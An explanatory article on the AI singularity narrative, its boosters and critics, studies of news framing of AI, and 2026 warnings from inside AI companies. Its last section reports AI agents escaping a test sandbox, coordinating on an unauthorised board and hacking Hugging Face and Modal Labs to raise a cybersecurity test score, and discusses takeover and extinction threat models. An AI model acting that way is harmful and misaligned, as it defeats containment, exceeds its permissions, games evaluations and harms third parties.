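# Public opinion and media framing of the AI singularity, its critics, and the charge of being a Luddite

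## What is the singularity narrative, and who are its critics?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. The singularity narrative is the public story that accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is carrying society towards this point, perhaps within years. Some people tell it with hope, some with fear, and many with both. It began some seventy years ago in a conversation between mathematicians, spread through science fiction and popular futurology, and now appears in the public statements of companies that build AI. Its critics dispute the predicted dates, the mechanism, or whether the singularity is the right subject to discuss. Their opponents sometimes call them Luddites, after the English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816.

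### From von Neumann to Altman

The word "singularity" first appears in this narrative in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in 1957. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. (In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.) The recollection is one sentence in a long memoir and does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, argued that the accelerating industrial revolution was dangerous because technology had outgrown the geographical and political space that had kept it safe.

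The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought somebody would probably build one within the twentieth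 century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined the two ideas and made "the Singularity" a proper name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, large computer networks that "wake up", people joining themselves closely to computers, or biologists improving the human brain. He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the defining feature of the Singularity. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.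 He also wrote that if he was wrong, gains in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further gains required.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. His book *The Singularity Is Near* topped Amazon's list of science bestsellers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dated it to about 2045 by extending exponential trends in computing, meaning growth by a constant factor in each equal period. He also read Ulam's sentence as a claim that progress is exponential, but Ulam wrote only that it accelerates, which it can do without growing by a constant factor. Kurzweil expected humans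 to merge with their machines, whereas Vinge saw a risk that they would be left behind. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the date and stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor. He argued that rates of change will not become infinite and that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

By then the singularity had long been one of many stories about thinking machines. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018), a study of AI in the popular imagination, described talk of the singularity, science fiction and highly publicised AI events as sources of the public's picture of the future. Goode noted that journalists use Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, both as shorthand for the danger and to mock people who take the danger seriously. He accepted that much popular coverage is sensational and potentially misleading, but argued that the public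 needs evocative stories as a way into a technical subject.

The most prominent recent version of the singularity narrative comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He said humanity was close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. He also said that daily life had stayed surprisingly normal, and he expected people to go on adapting as "wonders become routine". His evidence for a takeoff was that researchers already used AI to do AI research faster. He conceded that this is different from a system that rewrites its own code unaided, and called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The term soon became jargon at OpenAI. In September 2026 the software developer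 Willison (2026) noticed that an OpenAI article used the initials RSI without explaining them.

### Three claims under one word

The word "singularity" now covers several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished three of them in a short essay and gave each a modest core claim and a strong form.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong form holds that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as the advocate of accelerating change.

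The *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an increasing rate. In his strong version of the idea, Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is below 1, the chain ends after an expected total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, which is two if *k* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *k* stays above 1, each round is larger than the one before until the process reaches a physical limit. Nobody knows *k* for future AI systems, and it may differ between kinds of improvement. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the loop into better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because training a model takes less time than building a factory. Runaway progress could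 therefore happen in software alone, or only once AI had also taken over the slower work on chips.

Vinge's *event horizon* claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and a future made by greater minds would differ in kind from anything before it. The strong form holds that such a future is completely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as clever as that mind.

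A person can accept any of these claims without the others. An economic historian may agree that change has been speeding up for five thousand years, attribute it to growing numbers of educated people, and see no reason why machines should take over the design work or why forecasting should fail. Someone else may think that technology has been stagnating for decades and still be persuaded by Good, whose argument requires only a machine that is good enough at designing machines, not a long trend. That person may even expect to foresee a fair amount of what follows, just as a spectator who cannot guess a chess program's next move can still predict that it will win. One mind well beyond the human level would be enough to create the horizon. Even if that mind came slowly, through biology, and never improved itself, people would struggle to foresee what it would do.

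The strong forms of these claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. The forecaster assumes that minds smarter than ours won't change the rate of progress, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, and that we can predict what they will do, which contradicts the event horizon claim.

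Altman's essay shows how easily the ideas of Vinge, Good and Kurzweil get mixed together. He borrows the term "event horizon" but then makes the kind of forecast Vinge thought impossible, covering 2026, 2027 and the 2030s, when he says people will still "swim in lakes". He describes self-reinforcing loops, which belong to Good's intelligence explosion, but places them on "one smooth curve", which is Kurzweil's picture. In *Past the event horizon?*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is Good's idea rather than Vinge's.

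People who mean different things by "singularity" can reach opposite conclusions about the same event. In July 2026, soon after news that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a response from Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, who said a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The two men could agree on these facts and still disagree about the singularity, because Altman means a gradual change that begins while people are still in charge, whereas Jackson means that people are no longer in charge.

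### Boosters, risk-warners and two kinds of critic

People who argue about AI in public disagree about how soon very powerful systems will arrive and what to worry about. Four positions recur, and the names used for them here are neutral descriptions.

A *booster* presents fast AI progress as mainly good. Altman, for example, argues that intelligence and energy have long been the limits on human progress, and that an abundance of both could make almost everything else possible.

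A *risk-warner*, whom opponents often call a "doomer", also expects very powerful AI but warns of catastrophe. Yudkowsky became the best-known example. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers do not know how to give an AI the goals they intend, so a superintelligence would pursue its own goals and humanity would not survive.

A *timeline sceptic* doubts that such systems will arrive soon, or by current methods. The doubt is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, argues that language models reproduce patterns from their training data and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar cases. He concludes that more data and computing power alone will not produce AGI.

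A *present-harms critic*, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objects to what AI does now to work, privacy, fairness, culture or the environment. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Gebru and three colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, argued that large language models absorb the prejudices of the web text they learn from, while their environmental harms fall on people who are unlikely to benefit.

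Boosters and risk-warners both expect AI progress to continue, but they disagree about where it leads. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, then attacked their reassurance because, in his view, the default is for everything "to be not fine". One person can also hold both attitudes. In his newsletter *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI as one of the best means the species has to advance itself, but considers it hubris or insanity to think that building it carries no risk. He adds that developers may soon build a system capable of developing its own successor. Good evidence that progress was about to stall would count against Altman, Yudkowsky and Clark, while good evidence that it will continue supports all three without showing which of them is right about where it leads.

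The two kinds of critic are just as easy to confuse, partly because one person can be both. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), Marcus complains of disinformation, lost privacy and the use of creative work without consent, all effects of systems he considers far from general intelligence. These views are consistent, because an unreliable tool can do damage when people rely on it. But the two criticisms need separate answers. If AGI arrived next year, Marcus would have been wrong about the timeline, but writers whose books were used as training data would still have the same grievance.

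### Frames and polls

Most people learn about these positions through the news, where the choice of emphasis can matter as much as the facts. Researchers call that choice framing. The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993). He defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not do all four.

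If a company announced that its AI system had written most of the code for the next version, an editor might choose any of these headlines.

- "AI that helps to build its successor could speed the search for cures"
- "AI is building its successor, and its makers cannot say where that ends"
- "AI company credits its own product with building its next product"

All three headlines could be used for the same report. In the first, the problem is disease, the research is admirable, and the implied remedy is to continue it. In the second, the problem is loss of control, the developers are its cause, and readers are encouraged to want development slowed. In the third, the problem is whether to believe a company with something to sell, and the remedy is an independent check.

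The title of Altman's essay is also a frame. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter essay, treats "gentle" as the start of the persuasion, a signal that the change will be large but manageable. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) goes further and takes Altman's central thesis to be that AI is "all upside". That overstates his position, since he writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that the safety problems still need solving. A fairer complaint would be that he gives these matters a few sentences amid many paragraphs of promise.

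How well a poll measures public opinion about the singularity depends heavily on how the pollster finds respondents. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses at random from a national list. The *margin of error* then measures how far a result may differ from the true figure by chance. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents split evenly, that is about 3 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many people. Volunteers recruited online for a panel have no known chance of selection, so any margin attached to the panel's results depends on the pollster's assumptions about how well the volunteers represent the population. The margin also doesn't cover errors from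 a leading question, or from a term such as "AGI" that respondents understand in different ways.

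## Do news media hype AI, fear it, or neither?

Many technologists complain that reporters are obsessed with killer robots. Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". By contrast, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, drew on research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* to conclude that industry leads most of the coverage, that its tone is generally positive, and that reporters often take claims about AI at face value. Newer studies don't fit either complaint well. They find considerable caution in the coverage, but also a tendency to treat AI's arrival as inevitable.

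The evidence comes from content analysis, in which people or software use fixed rules to record each article's topic, tone, sources or frame. Most of the articles studied are ordinary news about products, companies and policy. Their tone varies with the newspaper and the people quoted, and very few from before 2023 concerned the singularity.

### Newspapers from 1986 to 2021

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) has the longest series, though it covers only the New York Times. It extracted over 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from the more than three million articles the newspaper published from 1986 to mid-2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale, and ticked any hopes or fears it expressed from a list. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones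 by two or three to one throughout the period. The specific fears changed more than the overall mood. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s, while worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, at the start of a slump in the field known as an "AI winter".

The figures for particular fears are rougher than the overall ratio, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted did not express the concern. Requiring two ticks removed those errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

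*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found a more even balance in USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post. Three graduate students coded a random sample of 399 of the 2,485 articles that mentioned AI between January 2009 and September 2018, drawn in proportion to each paper's and each year's output. Of the sampled articles, 53% discussed at least one benefit and 48% at least one risk. Business was the most common main topic. Reporters cited someone from a company in 65% of the articles and a scientist in 29%. Negative articles became more common towards 2018. Reporters described risks such as misuse, job losses and invasion of privacy more specifically than any benefit, but stayed vague about threats to human existence.

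*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a much larger search and found few dramatic frames of any kind. It covered 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It then searched those for phrases typical of four frames. These were AI as a race between countries or companies ("Competition"), the danger of weapons that choose their own targets ("Killer Robots"), machines replacing human labour ("World Without Work"), and the promise of enormous wealth ("Economic Gold Rush").

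Only 2.6% of the AI articles matched any of the four themes. Competition appeared 1,702 times, World Without Work 688 times, Economic Gold Rush 670 times and Killer Robots 480 times. Killer Robots and World Without Work peaked as shares of AI coverage in 2015, and Economic Gold Rush in 2018. A list of phrases will miss fears and promises that are worded differently, so the true share is probably higher. Still, many of the remaining articles were plain financial reports or accounts of what AI companies were doing.

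CSET's sources also included services that distribute companies' press releases. Three of these, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 301 of the 670 uses of the Economic Gold Rush frame, while the New York Times accounts for seven. The Killer Robots frame appears 36 times in the three services and 121 times in the New York Times. Much of the most hopeful material was therefore companies' own publicity, which is weak evidence of whether journalists hype AI.

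In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to group 3,098 articles into 14 clusters by their distinctive words, and labelled each cluster as a frame. The articles came from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, and were published between January 2010 and May 2021. Two people coded 210 of them by hand, and their coding matched the program's in nine cases out of ten. Coverage became more critical over the decade. Just over half of the articles mentioned biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or disinformation, and the cluster on governing AI grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. The technology outlets, Wired and Gizmodo, were a little more positive than the two newspapers.

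These clusters show what reporters wrote about better than what views they took. A label such as "A.I. & Healthcare" covers both an article that welcomes a diagnostic program and one that exposes its errors. Graves-Sandriman (2026) makes this objection in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, saying that Nguyen and Hekman list topics rather than frames.

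### Caution and inevitability

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) set out to measure hype. It counted a period as one of hype only if coverage used language that raises expectations, such as talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and media attention was growing. The sample was 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables. Although the study is recent, the articles come from the year before ChatGPT, when AI coverage in the three papers had fallen from a peak in 2019.

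Few articles contained hype. The hype, such as comparisons of AI with electricity or fire, usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone with a stake in the product. Reporters wrote more often that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. One New York Times article presented Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz in 2011, as a lesson in hubris. About 53% of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and 57% said that some application worked well. Nine in ten focused on the present. In the 41% that compared the present with the future, reporters mostly expected improvement.

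Tone varied widely between newspapers, and even more depending on who was quoted. The table gives the share of articles in which benefits or costs dominated; in the rest, neither did. "Invested" people have a stake in the AI product under discussion, and include university researchers developing it.

| Articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
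| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Only invested people quoted | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others quoted | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people quoted | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| All articles | 208 | 46% | 37% |

João Magalhães and Rik Smit found a different kind of caution in AI coverage by the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they identified a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". Reporters treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and described governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. All three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

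Magalhães thinks journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. He also accepts that these companies have the power to push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, and reporters who describe that power are being accurate. His criticism is stronger when an article goes further and claims that nobody can stop the companies from doing this, because laws, strikes and customers' refusals can change how far a technology spreads.

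### Why the studies disagree

Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 published studies is the strongest evidence for Nielsen's view. Most of those studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The newer work might find caution because it covers a different period, uses different outlets, defines "hype" differently, or examines reporting that quotes different sources.

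The *period* studied explains part of the gap. In the New York Times, optimism about AI outweighed pessimism by at least two to one in the decades to 2016, but in 2021–22 slightly more articles dwelt on costs than on benefits. This looks like a shift in tone at one newspaper, although the two studies measured different things. Fast and Horvitz had workers judge attitudes to AI's future, while Vicsek and colleagues coded costs and benefits in articles mostly about the present, and found that articles about the future were more favourable.

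Researchers also disagree about the longer trend. Chuan and colleagues found that coverage became more negative between 2009 and 2018. Graves-Sandriman notes that a larger study by Korneeva and colleagues, covering British and American news from 1980 to 2020, found it becoming more positive. The different starting points may explain some of the disagreement, since the period from 1980 includes the disappointments of the AI winter. ChatGPT cannot explain the caution that Vicsek and colleagues found, because the articles they studied were published before its release.

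The choice of outlets makes a larger difference. The Wall Street Journal, which writes for business readers, supplied nearly half of Vicsek and colleagues' sample. Without it, costs dominate in 50 of the remaining 108 articles and benefits in 37, which reverses the overall result. Two research teams could therefore study the same year with the same rules and reach opposite conclusions about the media because only one included a financial newspaper. All of these choices also affect the findings of reviews that combine many studies.

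The meaning of "hype" matters just as much, because an article can be positive without containing any. A report that a program has cut a warehouse's costs by 5% is favourable and economic in Brause's terms, but it makes no grandiose claims. The Wall Street Journal was the most positive of the three papers yet used no more hype than the others, and some of its articles attacked AI hype. The Washington Post was the most critical paper overall but had the most articles with spectacular promises and the most with extreme warnings. The positive economic coverage in the review is therefore compatible with the scarcity of hype in the newer study.

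Graves-Sandriman's own case study shows that the same coverage can look like hype or fear, depending on whether a researcher counts excited words or concerns. She analysed 240 articles about generative AI in British newspapers and news sites from March to December 2023. Almost 64% of them used words such as "revolution", "transform" or "breakthrough", and the articles contained more positive than negative words. But they gave far more attention to specific concerns than to benefits, and the two main concerns were misinformation and a threat to human existence.

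Other definitions of hype are harder to test. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* describes it as a wave of rising expectations that disappointment often follows. Researchers can't identify such a wave from one year's articles, and the disappointment of 2021–22 could be the trough after an earlier peak. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, treats hype as a pervasive system that grows out of journalistic norms, digital platforms, the prestige of technical experts and the promises of a wealthy elite. These may be real pressures on reporters, but the definition is so broad that it is hard to say what coverage without hype would look like. Coverage can fail to meet the definition used by Vicsek and colleagues, but that definition counts only hopeful exaggeration. They acknowledge that later research should also consider "doomsday hype",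 which combines very high expectations of AI's powers with predictions of catastrophe.

The sources quoted explain differences between articles better than they explain the difference between studies. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people invested in AI, but in 12% of articles that quoted none. The kind of story could account for some of that gap, because articles about a product launch quote the maker and report good news, while articles about a scandal quote critics and report bad news. The figures therefore do not show how much adding a critic to an article would change its tone.

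Reporters in the newer study's sample cited someone from a business in about 75% of articles, compared with 65% in Chuan and colleagues' earlier sample, so the caution it found was not due to reporters no longer talking to companies. Some reporters raised doubts themselves. Among New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI, 38% still emphasised costs, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

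British coverage also appears to rely heavily on industry. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the different sources they identified, almost twice as many as universities did. These figures, which Nielsen cites from his own institute's research, show that companies largely choose what AI news is about, but not that reporters repeat the companies' enthusiasm. Nielsen has good evidence that industry leads the coverage, but "uncritical" is too strong for the New York Times and the Washington Post in 2021–22.

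### How an uncertain future comes to seem settled

Coverage can make a future look certain without extravagant language. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a close reading of British news by Brennen, Nielsen and the sociologist Philip Howard, found that journalists create this effect through the sources they choose and the comparisons they offer.

Suppose a newspaper reports on a program that reads medical scans. Its developer says the program will be in every hospital within five years, and the reporter quotes nobody else. A radiologist might have said that the trial left out the hardest cases, and a hospital manager might have said there was no money to buy it. Without them, the article covers when hospitals will get the program but not whether they will, even though the reporter has made no prediction and every quotation may be accurate.

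The article might also say that the program is "as good as a radiologist". The trial measured one task, perhaps spotting tumours in a prepared set of images, but the comparison suggests a radiologist's whole job, which includes deciding which scan a patient needs and explaining the result. Other reports compare other programs with drivers, translators and chess champions. These are separate systems, and the chess program cannot read a scan, but the news calls them all "AI". Readers can easily combine them into one machine with all of these abilities, even if no reporter claims that AGI exists. Brennen and his co-authors call this expectation a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that can solve almost any problem.

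News stories compare AI with people often enough that readers could plausibly combine separate tools into one impression of AI. Nguyen and Hekman describe research by Bunz and Braghieri, who studied four decades of British and American reporting on medical AI and found that journalists often portrayed it as superior to human experts. In Graves-Sandriman's sample from 2023, about 15% of articles used words that presented generative AI as human-like, and one described a Meta assistant that people would be able to "interact with like a person". Close reading can show that journalists use these techniques, but not how many readers combine the tools in this way.

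Cautious reporting can also make the future of AI seem settled. Vicsek and colleagues point out that articles that describe AI's present limits without discussing where the technology may go can imply that it will change only slowly. A reader who saw only accounts of clumsy chatbots in early 2022 would have been poorly prepared for the following year. Such omissions help sceptics of short AI timelines, much as reporting developers' claims unchallenged helps boosters.

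### How much of the news is about AGI or the singularity?

News media expressed little fear of AI until 2023. Fast and Horvitz had workers look for two forms of the singularity in articles, a good one that might bring immortality and a bad one in which machines replace or kill people. They plotted each as a yearly share of AI articles but gave no total for either. They found only 231 mentions of the broader fear of losing control of AI in thirty years, even though they counted a mention if just one worker marked it. Only 34 of the 399 articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample had threats of any kind as their main topic.

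CSET's Killer Robots frame appeared in only about 0.4% of the articles that mentioned AI, even though its phrases included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". In the three American newspapers in 2021–22, "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and when they did appear, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five of the 208 mentioned fear of mass job losses.

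However, in a study summarised by Graves-Sandriman, Sun and colleagues identified superintelligence and "strong AI" among the frames in British and American news from 1977 to 2019, and both presented AI positively. A frame can recur without being frequent, so this finding does not contradict the low counts elsewhere. But it suggests that some news about superior machines was admiring, which the complaint about killer robots leaves out.

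The threat to human existence was one of the two main concerns in the British articles from 2023, which suggests that the subject became more prominent in coverage after ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, because Graves-Sandriman studied a different country and only generative AI. But it gives some support to the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes of an "AI panic". She argues that journalists, by emphasising claims about extinction, draw attention away from discrimination and environmental damage. This is an objection from critics concerned with AI's present harms, and it is stronger for 2023 than for the decade before.

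None of these samples extends beyond 2023, so they miss coverage of reasoning models, AI agents, and the warnings from inside AI companies that were widely reported in September 2026. They also rely heavily on the New York Times, which appears in all six of the studies of American or international news described above and supplied 59% of the articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample. Even within that paper, a few people can shape the result. Nguyen and Hekman found that one reporter, Cade Metz, had written close to 200 articles about AI for Wired and the New York Times.

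The samples include few conservative outlets, which matters because another study, by Yi and colleagues, found left-leaning media more critical of AI. Most of the material is text from newspapers, websites and wire services. Graves-Sandriman left out broadcast transcripts, and the database she used held no pictures, so she could not tell whether sober reports ran with alarming images, such as a photograph of the Terminator.

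There is less research on other parts of the world, though it is growing. Wang and colleagues compared British, Chinese and Indian newspapers from 2011 to 2022 and, according to Nielsen, found that each country's reporting reflected its own priorities, hopes and fears. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (2026) examines how the language of African online news presents AI as an economic and technological imperative. Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025) summarize the direction of Chilean coverage in their study's title, *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*.

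## How did warnings from inside AI companies become major news in 2026?

In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, saying that AI could soon kill everyone. Within a week the heads of three AI companies had called for slower development, and the President of the United States had called the danger a hoax. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the British magazine Prospect points out. But this time the warning came from people building the technology, two months after AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other companies' computers.

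### A break-in and a letter

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In late August METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published its own investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

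A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX, an AI consultancy.

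The employees asked for the means to slow AI development rather than an immediate slowdown, a distinction many readers would have missed. A CNN report published by 6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), began by saying that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explained more exactly that they wanted tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Among other headlines listed in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, NBC News kept the word "tools", while Reuters wrote of an effort to "manage risks" and did not mention pace. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Someone who read only CNN's headline would have thought that the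 company wanted to slow down at once.

Open letters about AI had made news before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The New York Times report, quoted in techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*, opened with "more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk". That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed it, and the Times headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders". Both times, the newspaper emphasised who was giving the warning. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender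 (2023) objected that regulators needed research into real harms instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks".

### How "more than 10%" became a headline

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. In his announcement, which Hindustan Times quotes in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

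Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led a team that looks for flaws in its safety methods, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence act as its makers intended. He said the risk from present models was low, but he worried about a superintelligence that might arise once AI systems began to improve themselves. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, telling viewers that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

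The figure was the personal judgement of Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, about machines that nobody had built. He had not measured anything that could show the chance to be 10% rather than 1% or 40%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* nevertheless called the figure a "revelation" and linked it to the recent escapes by AI agents.

The following evening Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, discussed the figure with Victoria Derbyshire on the BBC's *Newsnight*. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years*, he said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1% and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one. Derbyshire asked him to confirm that 10% was not unreasonable, and when he did, she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

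Her reaction also became news. The text *Newsnight* posted with the clip included Derbyshire's question, Hinton's yes and her astonishment, but left out his remark that nobody knew how to make the estimate. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected responses from viewers, one of whom took her reaction as a sign that "anchors are breaking character". Prospect's essay treats her "Wow" as an example of credulity, which is a little harsh, since she went on to ask Hinton twice how AI could kill everyone. He first said the question was not worth speculating about, then mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos that an AI could cause just by talking to people.

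### From Amodei's essay to the November elections

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Altman agreed that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks, and Musk also supported Amodei.

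Trump responded on the Monday in a series of social media posts, calling AI's threat to humanity a hoax, comparing it with climate change, and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day he telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. His remarks on the call were milder. According to CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax*, he told the audience that "we have to be a little bit careful" but would not stop an industry.

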